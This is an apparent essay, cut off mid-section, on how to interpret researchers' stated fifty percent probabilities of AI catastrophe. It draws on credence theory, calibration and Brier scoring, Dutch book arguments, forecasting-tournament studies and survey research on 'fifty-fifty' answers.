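# What a stated fifty percent chance of AI catastrophe expresses

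## Probabilities of AI catastrophe and four readings of fifty percent

Some people who build or study artificial intelligence put a percentage on the chance that it ends in catastrophe. This number is usually called p(doom), which *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) explains as shorthand for a best guess at the probability of an AI doomsday. Researchers had shared such numbers for years, mostly with one another, before a far larger public came across them in September 2026.

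On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), replied that Coxon was right. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade" and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. According to Gaydio's *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans*, Hubinger also wrote that the risk from present models was low and that the worry was about AI that builds smarter versions of itself. Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate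 breaks containment* (2026).

Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, put the chance that "we all die" at about 50 percent in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), though he said the figure was not precise. Later in October Alex Turner, formerly a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the risk at one in three over ten years, according to EconoTimes (*Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity*, 2026). The mathematician Timothy Gowers remarked that 30 percent within five years is not an extreme position in some circles (*How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, 2026). Scribner listed an estimate of 10 to 20 percent from Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, who had told CNN in August that anyone who estimates probabilities like these is "really just making a wild guess". Scribner also listed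 estimates of around 20 percent from Elon Musk and 99.99 percent from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

That remark comes from a man who supplies one of the guesses, and it is a fair statement of the puzzle. When a researcher says "fifty percent", what does the listener learn about the researcher's state of mind?

### Credence

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, given as a number from 0 to 1 or as a percentage. Someone with a credence of 1 is certain the claim is true, and someone with a credence of 0.5 thinks it is equally likely to be true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes how philosophers and cognitive scientists model a person's opinions as a set of credences, and learning as revising them in light of new evidence. Two people can hold different credences in the same claim without either having miscalculated,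 because they may have different evidence or weigh it differently.

A frequency describes how often something happens. "Half of all coin tosses land heads" is a statement about coins, and anyone can check it by tossing some. A probability can also come from a model. A weather service runs its model dozens of times from slightly different starting conditions and counts the runs in which it rains. If it rains in 15 runs out of 50, the raw figure is 30 percent, which forecasters can then correct against the record of past days. Researchers estimate p(doom) by judgment, using arguments, analogies and some experiments on current systems. They have no set of earlier civilisations that built superintelligence from which to calculate a frequency, and no simulation of the next thirty years that they could run fifty times.

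Andrew Lohn, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, illustrates the difficulty in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026) with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. The visible sides suggest a one in three chance of rolling a star, but the true chance could be as low as one in six or as high as four in six. Part of the uncertainty is randomness, since nobody knows which side will come up. The rest is epistemic uncertainty, or lack of knowledge, since nobody has looked at the other three sides. Lohn argues that epistemic uncertainty dominates with AI.

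One stated probability can therefore rest on very different amounts of evidence. Lohn splits a credence of 25 percent into evidence for catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance. The split could be 0.25, 0.75 and 0, or it could be 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, because in both cases the evidence is three to one against catastrophe. Likewise, a person who has weighed a large body of evidence and found it evenly balanced can say "fifty percent", and so can a person with only a scrap of evidence on each side.

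### Why nobody can check the number in the usual way

Forecasters normally earn trust through calibration, the match between their stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days given a 30 percent chance of rain, and likewise for other probabilities. Testing this takes many forecasts, because a single forecast of 50 percent is consistent with the event either happening or not happening.

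Calibration has another weakness that matters for a forecast of 50 percent. Suppose that five out of ten claims turn out to be true. A forecaster who gave every claim a 50 percent chance is perfectly calibrated but has given no information about which claims are true. Another forecaster gave the five true claims a 90 percent chance and the five false ones a 10 percent chance. This forecaster was closer to the truth on every claim but is badly calibrated, because the "90 percent" claims came true every time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* mentions this sort of case as a reason some authors find calibration a poor measure of degrees of belief.

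Scoring rules do better, since they reward being near the truth on each question. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. An answer of 10 percent scores 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. Only an answer of 50 percent gets the same score, 0.25, whether or not the event happens.

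The scheme cannot score forecasts of extinction, because no one would be left to work out the 0.81. In every world where someone survives to calculate the scores, the forecaster who said zero has the best record. Bets fail for the same reason. A standard way to measure a credence is to ask what price a person would pay for a ticket worth one pound if the claim comes true, but a ticket on human extinction is worthless to its holder either way. The person may still have a credence that the bet cannot measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes the general point that bets cannot reveal a person's probability for an unverifiable event, which leaves the betting account of credence incomplete.

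Forecasting researchers have looked for ways around this problem. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) describe the subject as one with extreme stakes and slow feedback on accuracy. One of their proposals is to score people on how well they predict other forecasters' judgments. This can be done now, but it rewards people for knowing what informed opinion is, even if that opinion is wrong.

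The other way is to test people on related questions that resolve sooner. A tournament on existential risk held from June to October 2022 brought together subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, and some of its short-run questions have since resolved. The two groups did about equally well, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The short-run results therefore give little reason to trust one group over the other about 2100, and skill at short-range questions may not carry over to an unprecedented event.

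Some versions of doom would leave people alive to see who had been right. For example, AI systems might take control while people lived on. Whether that outcome counts as doom depends on the speaker.

### Which event, and by when

Four events commonly go under the name of AI catastrophe:

- extinction, in which every human dies;
- AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power and people may or may not survive;
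- permanent loss of human control, which could also come about gradually, with no seizure at any point;
- a ruined future, in which humanity may well survive but ends up with far less than it could have had.

The probabilities of these outcomes can differ widely. A person who gives AI takeover a 50 percent chance and thinks half of all takeovers would kill everyone gives extinction by takeover a 25 percent chance. In the 2022 tournament, which covered all causes and not just AI, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6 percent chance of human extinction (Forecasting Research Institute, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*).

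Technical vocabulary only partly helps. "Existential risk", as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it, covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, as a commenter points out in the LessWrong discussion *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)*. Gowers explicitly uses "x-risk" to mean only extinction by AI. "Doom" has no agreed definition. In a forum poll, *Quick polls on AGI doom*, about 80 percent of the 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom. The sample is too small and self-selected to establish common usage, but it shows that readers of one forum disagreed about the word.

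A comment under King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) gives an example of two people using the term for different outcomes. Alice says her p(doom) is 90 percent, meaning disempowerment. Bob, who has extinction in mind, asks why AIs would kill everyone. When asked for his own number, he says 5 percent. He considers disempowerment 95 percent likely and is prepared to accept it, but Alice leaves believing that he thinks disempowerment is very unlikely. Neither notices that they agree about the facts.

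The time frame is just as ambiguous. King lists "within 5-10 years" and "within 80-200 years" among the things people mean, and says the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses the term for AI killing humanity at any point in the future. If the risk were the same every year, which is unrealistic, fifty percent over ten years would be about 6.7 percent a year, and fifty percent over a century about 0.7 percent a year.

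Deadlines also change in retelling. Less than two weeks after Hubinger's post, The Irish Times ran a column titled *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026). Hubinger had said ten percent "within the next decade", and the title seems to combine that figure with Coxon's "end of the decade". On the same assumption of a constant yearly risk, ten percent over ten years would be a little over four percent by the end of 2030.

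Estimates also differ in their conditions. Some people give the probability of catastrophe if someone builds superintelligence, while others give the overall probability. If there is a 60 percent chance that someone builds it this century, and superintelligence is the only source of the risk, a conditional 50 percent becomes 30 percent overall. The forecast may also assume that governments and companies carry on as they are. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger, objects to p(doom) partly because the useful number would depend on what people do. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces the thread in which he writes this. Turner attached a similar condition to the one-in-three estimate.

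### Four things a speaker might mean

Even when a researcher has named the event, the deadline and the conditions, a stated fifty percent chance can be read in at least four ways. More than one reading can apply to the same person, who might hold a rough credence and also want to raise the alarm, but each leads to different expectations about how that person will behave.

The researcher may mean the number literally, as a credence that catastrophe is as likely as survival. If so, it should stay about the same from week to week unless there is relevant news, and then it should move in the direction the news supports. The researcher's answers to related questions should also be consistent. The researcher should give a fifty percent chance that the catastrophe does not happen, and no more than a fifty percent chance that it happens by an earlier deadline. The researcher should also disagree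 with anyone who says the right answer is twenty or eighty percent.

People also say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea. According to *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda once declined to give an interviewer a p(doom) because he was not particularly confident in his answer. Someone who says "fifty" in this sense is also declining to answer, but less openly. If people use the number this way, an open request for a probability should produce more answers of fifty percent than a marked scale does, an effect psychologists have tested for on other topics. Someone with no idea might also give fifty percent each to extinction, survival under AI rule and a good future, which can't all be right because they add up to 150 percent. If asked whether they really mean "as likely as not", they should say they don't.

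Fifty percent may also stand for a wide range, such as 10 to 90 percent, with the speaker giving the midpoint because the interviewer wanted one figure. This is a stronger claim than having no idea, since it rules out a probability of one in a thousand. Philosophers represent this kind of belief with a set of probabilities instead of a single one. A speaker who holds it should readily give the range when asked and defend its ends more firmly than its middle. The speaker's single figure may change from day to day without new information, while the range stays roughly the same. Axios suggests that inside an AI lab, a 10 percent p(doom) can be "shorthand for enormous uncertainty", which would fit either a wide range or having no idea.

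Finally, the number may be a warning, chosen to alarm listeners. If so, we should expect the speaker to attach a demand to it, such as a treaty or a pause, to change it more with the audience than with the evidence, and to care little whether fifty is more accurate than thirty. But speakers can also lower a number to suit an audience. Coxon's post accused executives and senior researchers of softening their language in the press "to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. A gap between someone's public and private figures is therefore evidence that the audience matters, but we have to check separately whether the public figure is higher or lower.

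## The case that fifty percent is a real degree of belief

Precise Bayesians hold that a rational person has exactly one credence, or degree of belief, in any claim they understand. On this view, a researcher who gives AI catastrophe a fifty percent chance is describing a state of mind, just like someone who gives a tossed coin a fifty percent chance of landing heads. The number needn't come from a frequency or a model, but it has to fit with the researcher's other credences and change according to Bayes' theorem when new evidence comes in.

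Most people don't find a number in their heads when they look for one. A precise Bayesian can accept this and treat the stated figure as a rough measurement of the belief, much as people can guess their own weight without scales. Irving's remark that his fifty percent was not precise is consistent with this view. The precise Bayesian will find it harder to establish that there is, or should be, a single number to measure.

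### Prices and preferences

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 to measure beliefs through choices, and fifty percent was his starting point. Suppose a woman would rather have a holiday than a new coat, and there is some claim whose truth doesn't matter to her in itself. She can have the holiday if the claim is true and the coat if it is false, or the other way round. If she has no preference between these gambles, her credence in the claim is one half, because if she thought either answer more likely, she would prefer the gamble that gave her the holiday in that case. Ramsey used such cases to build a scale of how much a person values different outcomes, then used that scale to work out other credences from the gambles the person would accept.

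Ramsey also remarked in passing that someone whose credences break the rules of probability could have a "book" of losing bets made against them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces a large literature to that remark. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed the idea in 1937 by identifying a credence with a price. The philosopher Alan Hájek gives the simplest case, in which a credence of one half in heads corresponds to valuing a $1 bet on heads at 50 cents. De Finetti's bettor must be willing to either buy or sell at the stated price, which removes the incentive to quote a false one.

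A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person has a credence of 0.51 that a claim is true and 0.51 that it is false. The claim might be that parliament will pass a certain law this year.

1. The person pays 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the law passes.
2. The person pays another 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't.
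3. Exactly one of the tickets pays out, so the person has spent $1.02 to get $1.

If both credences had been 0.49, the bookmaker would have bought the two tickets from this person for 98 cents and collected a dollar. The guaranteed loss disappears only when the credences add up to 1. De Finetti called credences coherent if no set of bets guarantees a loss to the person who holds them. In 1955 Lehman and Kemeny independently proved that anyone whose credences obey the rules of probability cannot be made to lose this way, at least when the number of bets is finite.

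A similar argument covers changes of mind. Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, describes a bettor who loses two cents through bets placed at different times. Suppose she gives a certain report a 20 percent chance of appearing. She thinks the law has a 50 percent chance of passing if the report appears, but when she sees the report she will raise that to 60 percent. A bookmaker sells her a ticket for 2 cents that pays 10 cents if the report appears. He also buys a ticket from her for 50 cents that pays $1 if the law passes, and they agree to cancel this sale if the report does not appear. If there is no report, she is down 2 cents. If the report appears, she gains 8 cents on the first ticket but loses 10 cents by paying 60 cents for a ticket identical to the one she sold for 50, so she is again down 2 cents.

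To avoid this, she has to adopt the credence she already assigned on the supposition that the report appears. Philosophers call this rule conditionalisation. It means that a Bayesian who says "fifty percent" has also committed herself to what the number will be after each piece of news that might arrive.

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the American statistician Leonard Savage derived probabilities from a person's choices without using a bookmaker. He assumed that a rational person can rank any two actions, that the rankings don't run in circles, and that a choice between two actions depends only on the situations in which their results differ. With some more technical assumptions, these imply that the person chooses as if weighting the value of each outcome by its probability, and that only one set of probabilities fits the choices. A wheel of fortune can measure one of these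 probabilities. Someone chooses between winning a prize if the law passes and winning the same prize if the wheel stops in a red zone. The zone shrinks if they prefer the wheel and grows if they prefer the law, until they no longer care which they get. The red share of the wheel is then their credence that the law will pass.

The arguments are better at showing that credences should be consistent than at showing that they should be precise. De Finetti assumed a single price for buying and selling, and Savage assumed that people can rank any two actions. Someone who would buy the ticket for up to 30 cents, sell it for 70 cents or more, and refuse to trade in between can avoid every sure loss without having a single price. (The philosopher Adam Elga has a separate argument against people like this, based on series of bets.)

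The sure loss is more plausibly a symptom of inconsistency than the reason to avoid it. People can decline to bet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and a bookmaker who took the other side of each bet would give the incoherent person a sure gain. The two tickets together are worth exactly a dollar, so a person who pays $1.02 for them has put two values on the same thing. Ramsey and de Finetti both thought of incoherence as a kind of inconsistency.

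### When the bettors may not survive

A ticket that pays out on human extinction is worthless to its holder, and the price someone would pay for a ticket on survival may not reflect their beliefs either. Someone who only cares about money they can spend later would pay almost a full dollar for a ticket worth $1 if humanity survives, because the dollar would be no use to them if it didn't. They would pay about the same as someone certain of survival, whatever they believe. Ramsey's test fails too, since it needs a claim whose truth doesn't matter to the person in itself.

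A loan partly solves this problem. A sceptic gives a pessimist $100 today, and the pessimist promises to repay $200 in ten years if people are still around. A pessimist who puts the chance of extinction by then at fifty percent expects to repay $100 on average and can enjoy the money in the meantime. But an ordinary $100 loan at about 7 percent annual interest also grows to $200 in ten years, so someone with no fear of AI might take the deal because they need the cash.

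Savage's approach requires preferences but no payout, so it can in principle cover extinction. A person can prefer a safe but poorer future to a gamble between a splendid one and extinction. But such choices depend on how much the person values each future as well as how likely they think it is. A researcher with a credence of 5 percent and another with 50 percent might both support a pause in AI development, and an observer who didn't know their values could not tell which researcher held which credence.

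Another kind of argument doesn't require anyone to bet or choose. *Should we agree?* (2022) distinguishes pragmatic arguments for the rules of credence, such as the betting ones, from epistemic arguments, which concern how well credences serve the aim of having accurate beliefs. The Brier score is one measure of inaccuracy. Whichever claim turns out true, the earlier credences of 0.51 and 0.51 have a total score of 0.49² + 0.51², or 0.5002, while credences of 0.5 and 0.5 score exactly 0.5. The incoherent pair is therefore certain to be slightly less accurate, and every other incoherent pair is likewise certain to be less accurate than some coherent pair.

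The accuracy argument still applies to extinction. If humanity dies out, a forecast of 50 percent was closer to the truth than a forecast of 10 percent, even though nobody is left to score them. This argument therefore seems the better of the two for p(doom). Like the others, though, it only tests whether a person's credences fit together. Someone who gives catastrophe 50 percent and its absence 50 percent passes, as does someone who gives them 0.1 percent and 99.9 percent.

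### Alexander's defence of numbers for one-off events

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defends putting a percentage even on the end of the world, which many people would think silly even if they accept percentages for bets on legislation. His *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) starts with language. Suppose a team of experts concludes that a landing on Mars before 2050 is "very unlikely". A landing on Pluto and a trip to the Andromeda galaxy by then are also very unlikely, but the three are not equally hard. The team could invent and define more phrases to mark the differences, or it could just say "about 5 percent" for Mars.

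Alexander argues that a probability doesn't describe how much the speaker knows. He is answering the usual complaint that people who give a number like this are claiming knowledge nobody has. He gives three examples: a fair coin, a coin biased in an unknown direction, and an unspecified process whose outcomes someone has secretly sorted into "heads" and "tails". The probability of heads is 50 percent in all three, although the speaker knows a great deal about the fair coin and almost nothing about the process. He makes the same point about ordinary speech. "No" is the right answer to whether vaccines cause autism, and also to whether drinking monkey blood does. Dozens of excellent studies support the answer about vaccines, while the only basis for the answer about monkey blood is that nobody has ever had a reason to suspect it. Listeners who want to know how much evidence supports an answer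 can ask.

Alexander also points to Samotsvety, a group of very successful forecasters. If Samotsvety gives a president a 17 percent chance of impeachment, that number has properties that 38 percent lacks. Events the group puts at 17 percent happen about 17 percent of the time, other good forecasters would give similar numbers, the figure changes with the news, and a trader who relied on it would do better in the long run than one who picked a number at random. Alexander sees no reason to deny that such a number is the chance of impeachment. He says anyone with a philosophical objection can call it a "shmrobability" and use it the same way.

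Scott Alexander accepts that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than probabilities about impeachment, but thinks a number is still the best way to express a lightly held opinion. He argues that someone who knew nothing about the matter should say 50 percent, by the principle of indifference, which gives equal shares to possibilities when nothing favours one of them. The podcast episode *Contra Scott Alexander on probability* attacks this use of 50 percent. But Alexander doesn't think anyone is completely ignorant about AI. He thinks the starting estimate should be low, because most technologies have not destroyed the world and the world has lasted a very long time, and that the specific arguments about AI then raise it. His own figure for AI destroying all humans before 2100 is 20 percent.

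On Alexander's account, a researcher who sincerely gives AI extinction a fifty percent chance is making a bold claim, because they must think the arguments for danger are strong enough to raise a low starting probability that far.

### Two coins at fifty percent

His point about information is easiest to see with numbers. Imagine one coin of unknown bias, where every possible long-run share of heads from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. Another coin looks ordinary, and experience with such coins is worth about 200 tosses, half of them heads. Statisticians write the two starting beliefs as Beta(1,1) and Beta(100,100). For a belief Beta(a,b), after h heads and t tails, the probability of heads on the next toss is

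(a + h) / (a + b + h + t).

Before any toss, the estimated chance of heads is 1/2 for the unknown coin and 100/200 for the ordinary one. After each coin lands heads three times in a row, the estimate rises to 4/5 for the unknown coin and 103/203 for the ordinary one.

| | Unknown coin | Ordinary coin |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of heads before any toss | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of heads after three heads | 80% | 50.7% |
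| Heads in a row needed to reach 80% | 3 | 300 |
| Chance, before any toss, of three heads in a row | 25% | 12.7% |

A credence is resilient if new evidence would move it very little. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, following Brian Skyrms, describes resilience as invariance under conditionalisation. He gives the example of a coin toss, where learning about the weather or the time of day would not change the credence in heads. Learning the coin's exact position and speed as it left the hand would change it greatly, so resilience is relative to a kind of evidence. The credence in the ordinary coin is highly resilient to seeing a few more tosses, while the credence in the unknown coin is not.

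John Maynard Keynes drew a similar distinction between the probability of a conclusion and the amount of relevant evidence behind it. He called the amount "weight". Peden (2018) keeps Keynes's phrase "weight of argument" because people also use "weight of evidence" for other things, such as how strongly the evidence favours one side in court. In Keynes's sense, the ordinary coin's 50 percent has more weight than the unknown coin's.

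Weight and resilience usually rise together, but evidence can add weight while lowering resilience. Suppose an inspector reports that a coin has the same face on both sides, without saying which face. The report is a lot of relevant evidence, and the credence in heads stays at 50 percent, but a single toss will now move it to 0 or 100. Research on AI could have a similar effect if it showed that the outcome depended on one unanswered question.

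An AI catastrophe can't be repeated like a coin toss, so evidence about its probability has to come from other sources, such as experiments, accidents and new arguments. Suppose two researchers both say fifty percent. One expects next year's alignment experiments to move the figure to either 20 or 80 percent, with equal chances. The other expects them to move it to either 48 or 52, also with equal chances. Both are coherent, because the average of each researcher's expected future figures equals the present one. (If it didn't, the researcher should already have changed the estimate.) But somebody who heard only "fifty percent" from each couldn't tell them apart.

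### What rounding costs forecasters

If stated probabilities were mostly noise, making them vaguer would do no harm. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tested this on 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament sponsored by the research arm of the US intelligence agencies. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 people made forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. The questions were not chosen to suit statistical models, and most of the forecasters relied on judgment.

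Friedman and colleagues divided the scale from 0 to 100 percent into equal bins, moved each forecast to the middle of its bin, and calculated how much worse the Brier scores became. Two bins roughly correspond to calling something only likely or unlikely, and three to low, medium and high. Seven bins are about as fine as the standard phrases in US intelligence reports.

| Forecasts rounded to | Average loss of accuracy, all forecasters | Average loss, superforecasters |
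|---|---|---|
| 2 bins | 31.4% | 562% |
| 3 bins | 11.8% | 236% |
| 7 bins | 1.9% | 40.4% |

The percentage losses for superforecasters, the best 2 percent of participants each year, are very large partly because their scores were so good that a small absolute loss was a large proportional one. A well-calibrated forecaster who says 1 percent has an expected Brier score of 0.0099. Rounding to two bins turns the 1 percent into 25 percent, which adds 0.0576 to the expected score and makes it almost seven times as bad. A few extreme cases also pull the average up. The median loss with two bins was lower, at 142 percent.

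Precision improved accuracy much less near the middle of the scale. Rounding forecasts between 43 and 56 percent to seven bins worsened scores by 1.3 percent on average, and by 1.8 percent for superforecasters, compared with 85.8 percent for superforecasters at the two ends. Arithmetic explains most of this difference. Rounding 55 percent to 50 worsens a calibrated forecaster's expected score by about 1 percent, while rounding 1 percent to 7 worsens it by 36 percent. Accuracy therefore depends very little on whether a researcher who says "fifty" would have said 47 on reflection, but a good deal on whether the researcher should have said 5.

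On average, superforecasters could reliably sort their judgments into 11.3 bins, each about nine percentage points wide. Alexander claims more precision than this, citing research in which the last digit of a forecast like 23 percent carries information. But the threshold for counting a distinction as reliable was deliberately cautious, so it may have missed small benefits from finer distinctions.

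The study by Friedman and colleagues has one weakness in its design. Everyone gave numbers, which the researchers rounded afterwards, so the study did not compare people who answered in numbers with people who answered in words. The results still show that the original numbers contained information that coarser categories would have lost. That is enough to answer the charge that numbers add nothing to judgments about complicated political events.

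### From a few months to the end of the century

On average, people in the tournament made their forecasts 76 days before the question closed. Friedman and colleagues checked that the results held for shorter and longer horizons within their data, but they say the data cannot describe forecasts over several years. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) describes similar conditions in the wider programme, with horizons from a few weeks to several months and scoring criteria fixed in advance. Each question also had to be clear enough for a judge to settle it, a requirement that hardly any statement of p(doom) would have met.

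Practice also seems to have helped the forecasters. People who had received an hour of training in probability could make finer distinctions, and so could people who answered more questions, though the second result may partly reflect having more data on them. Education, numeracy and style of thinking predicted almost nothing once the researchers controlled for forecasting skill. This suggests that people can learn to forecast events like elections more precisely, but it is less encouraging for p(doom), because nobody can make repeated forecasts of extinction and check the results.

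Scoring also changes how forecasters behave. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) notes that forecasters who turn out wrong can always say that the event almost happened, or that it will happen eventually. In a tournament, repeated losses increase the pressure to admit a mistake. A researcher who gave a fifty percent chance of catastrophe by 2030 would face no such pressure in 2031 if no catastrophe had occurred, and could say that the world had been lucky or that the timing was slightly off.

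Like Samotsvety's 17 percent, a researcher's figure for AI extinction can still respond sensibly to news, but it lacks the other properties that made Samotsvety's forecast special. No one can check its calibration on similar events, there is no long run in which people who rely on it come out ahead, and well-informed people give widely different figures. Alexander's move from 17 percent for impeachment to 20 percent for extinction therefore seems too quick. The tournament results make it believable that a researcher's fifty percent contains real information, but they leave open whether it is any closer to the truth than someone else's 10 percent.

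### What the single number leaves out

Karl Popper stated the strongest objection to the precise view as a paradox. Someone gives heads a 50 percent chance on an untested coin, then tosses it a million times and gets heads almost exactly half the time. The probability of heads on the next toss is still 50 percent. The number was meant to represent the person's state of belief, but it hasn't changed despite an enormous amount of new evidence. Most people would likewise want to treat a newcomer's fifty percent on AI differently from that of someone who has studied the subject for twenty years.

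Bayesians reply that the fifty percent is only one of the person's credences, and that the million tosses changed many others. Before the tosses, when the person thought every bias equally likely, their credence that the next thousand tosses would contain between 450 and 550 heads was about 10 percent. Afterwards it is over 99 percent. Their credence in three heads in a row has fallen from 25 percent to about 12.5 percent. Seeing three heads would have raised their credence in heads on the next toss to 80 percent before the million tosses, but would barely change it now. Conditionalisation links all these credences, so how the belief would respond to evidence already reflects the difference in knowledge, and the fifty percent doesn't need a second number attached to it.

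This seems right as an account of belief, at least for coins. But a listener hears only one credence and has to guess the rest. Alexander's advice to ask is sensible, and a researcher with a real credence in catastrophe should be able to say roughly what would move it and how far. If the researcher can't name any result that would move it to 30 or 70 percent, the credence may be extremely resilient, like the credence in the ordinary coin. But with a subject as unsettled as AI, the researcher more likely hasn't worked out what the fifty percent commits them to.

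Even if everybody asks, people will still disagree about whether to prefer the ordinary coin to the unknown one when betting on the next toss, with no chance to test either first. To a precise Bayesian, the two bets are worth the same because each has a fifty percent chance of winning. Many people would rather bet on the ordinary coin, even after hearing the Bayesian explanation.

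## The case that fifty percent means "I don't know"

People can say "fifty-fifty" to mean "I don't know". A man asked whether his neighbours will move house this year may say it without having weighed the two possibilities at all. The Bayesian account assumes that someone who says "fifty percent" is reporting a number, but a researcher who talks about AI catastrophe in this everyday way hasn't estimated the danger, let alone estimated it to be high.

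A single answer can't show which use the speaker has in mind. Survey researchers have a better chance of telling, because they ask thousands of people the same question and can look for patterns in the answers. Most of their evidence is about health and money.

### The blip at fifty

By the late 1990s several surveys had asked people for the chances of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer. Answers spiked at exactly 50, though one would expect fewer and fewer answers towards the higher numbers. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, called this spike a "blip" and ran two studies to find its cause, comparing different ways of asking for a probability. The blip appeared with open questions, where people had to come up with their own number, and vanished when they answered on a scale that showed the options.

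Someone who believed the chance was 50 percent could easily find 50 on a scale. If the fifties disappear when the scale appears, many of the people who gave them probably didn't have that number in mind. Interviews also support this. People who answered open questions while thinking aloud commonly used "fifty-fifty" to express uncertainty, according to a later summary in Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018), *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*. On this explanation, people think of the phrase first and then give the number that goes with it.

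Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2000), in *Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability*, used a large sample of adolescents and adults to study what makes the blip larger. People said "50" more often when asked about the risk to one individual than about the percentage of a population that would be affected. So "What is the chance that Anna, who smokes, will get lung cancer?" should draw more fifties than "What percentage of smokers will get lung cancer?" Children, less educated adults and people who were worse with numbers also gave more fifties, as did people judging events they felt less control over.

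Several of these conditions hold when an interviewer asks a researcher for their p(doom). The question is usually open-ended. It concerns a single event, so nobody can restate the probability as a percentage of a population. The researcher may also feel unable to control the outcome. Low numeracy is the exception, since AI researchers work with probabilities all the time.

### Asking people what they meant

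In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked 1,020 people for the chance that they would live, or die, in the next ten years. They then asked whether the answer was a good estimate or the person didn't know the chances. People who had answered 50 were more likely to say they didn't know than people who had given other numbers. Less educated and less numerate people answered 50 more often, and their greater tendency to say they didn't know statistically explained this difference.

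The researchers also checked the answers against people's age and health. Older people, people with diseases and people who often see specialists should on average give themselves a higher chance of dying. Answers that people had explained as "don't know" followed this pattern less closely than answers they had called good estimates. This makes it hard to argue that the people who said "don't know" were just being modest about sound judgments.

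In their 2018 study, Bruine de Bruin and Carman offered half of a much larger Dutch sample four explanations for their answers. Two described the answer as a relatively good estimate. The others were "I actually have no idea about the chances" and "No one can know the chances". These last two differ because having no idea is a fact about the speaker, and even a well-informed person can believe that no one can know. Hinton's remark about wild guesses is closer to "no one can know".

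People with above-average numeracy chose "No one can know" for about half of the answers they explained, and less numerate people chose it for nearly two thirds. But choosing it made an answer of 50 only two or three percentage points more likely, other things being equal, and it made an answer of 0 more likely by about as much. Most people who think the chances are unknowable evidently still give a number other than 50.

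### The Dutch experiment

In their 2018 study, Bruine de Bruin and Carman mainly wanted to test response modes on a sample large enough to trust. They analysed answers from 5,366 people, drawn from an online panel that represents the Dutch population. After two warm-up questions about the next day's weather, people judged the chances of dying, catching flu and getting heart disease, with and without precautions such as a flu shot. There were eighteen questions in all.

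The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three response modes. About 1,800 people typed a number, and about as many clicked on a line running from 0 to 100 percent. The rest clicked on the same line and then saw a magnified view of the area around their click, where they could give a more exact answer.

| Average share of a person's answers that were 50 | Open question | Line | Line with magnifier |
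|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 13% | 3% | 1% |
| After rounding to whole numbers | 13% | 9% | 8% |
| After rounding, less numerate people | 15% | 10% | 8% |
| After rounding, more numerate people | 10% | 7% | 6% |

The figures as recorded exaggerate the effect. The computer stored clicks to two decimal places, so a person who aimed for 50 and hit 49.8 didn't count as having said 50. With clicks rounded to whole numbers, which is fairer, the line removed 4 of the 13 percentage points, or a little under a third of the fifties. Even that could be too many, because some people who meant 50 will have landed on 49 or 51. It could also be too few, because some people with no idea will have clicked on the middle of the line. The experiment therefore gives only a rough idea of how many fifties mean "I don't know".

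The blip at 50 did not vanish this time. On the line, 50 still received 9 percent of the answers, compared with about 1 percent if people had spread their answers evenly over the whole numbers from 0 to 100.

More surprisingly, the answers as a group fitted the facts no less well when people moved away from 50 on the line. If those people had known nothing, the line would have scattered their answers at random and made the fit worse. The correlation between age and the stated chance of dying within ten years was 0.43 with the open question and 0.49 with the line. The correlation between people's stated chance of flu without a shot and whether they got the shot over the next four months rose from 0.27 to 0.38. Most of the other correlations the researchers checked did not differ significantly between the two formats, and none was significantly worse on the line. Many people who say "fifty-fifty"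 seem to have some relevant knowledge that the open question fails to draw out.

### Removing the excess

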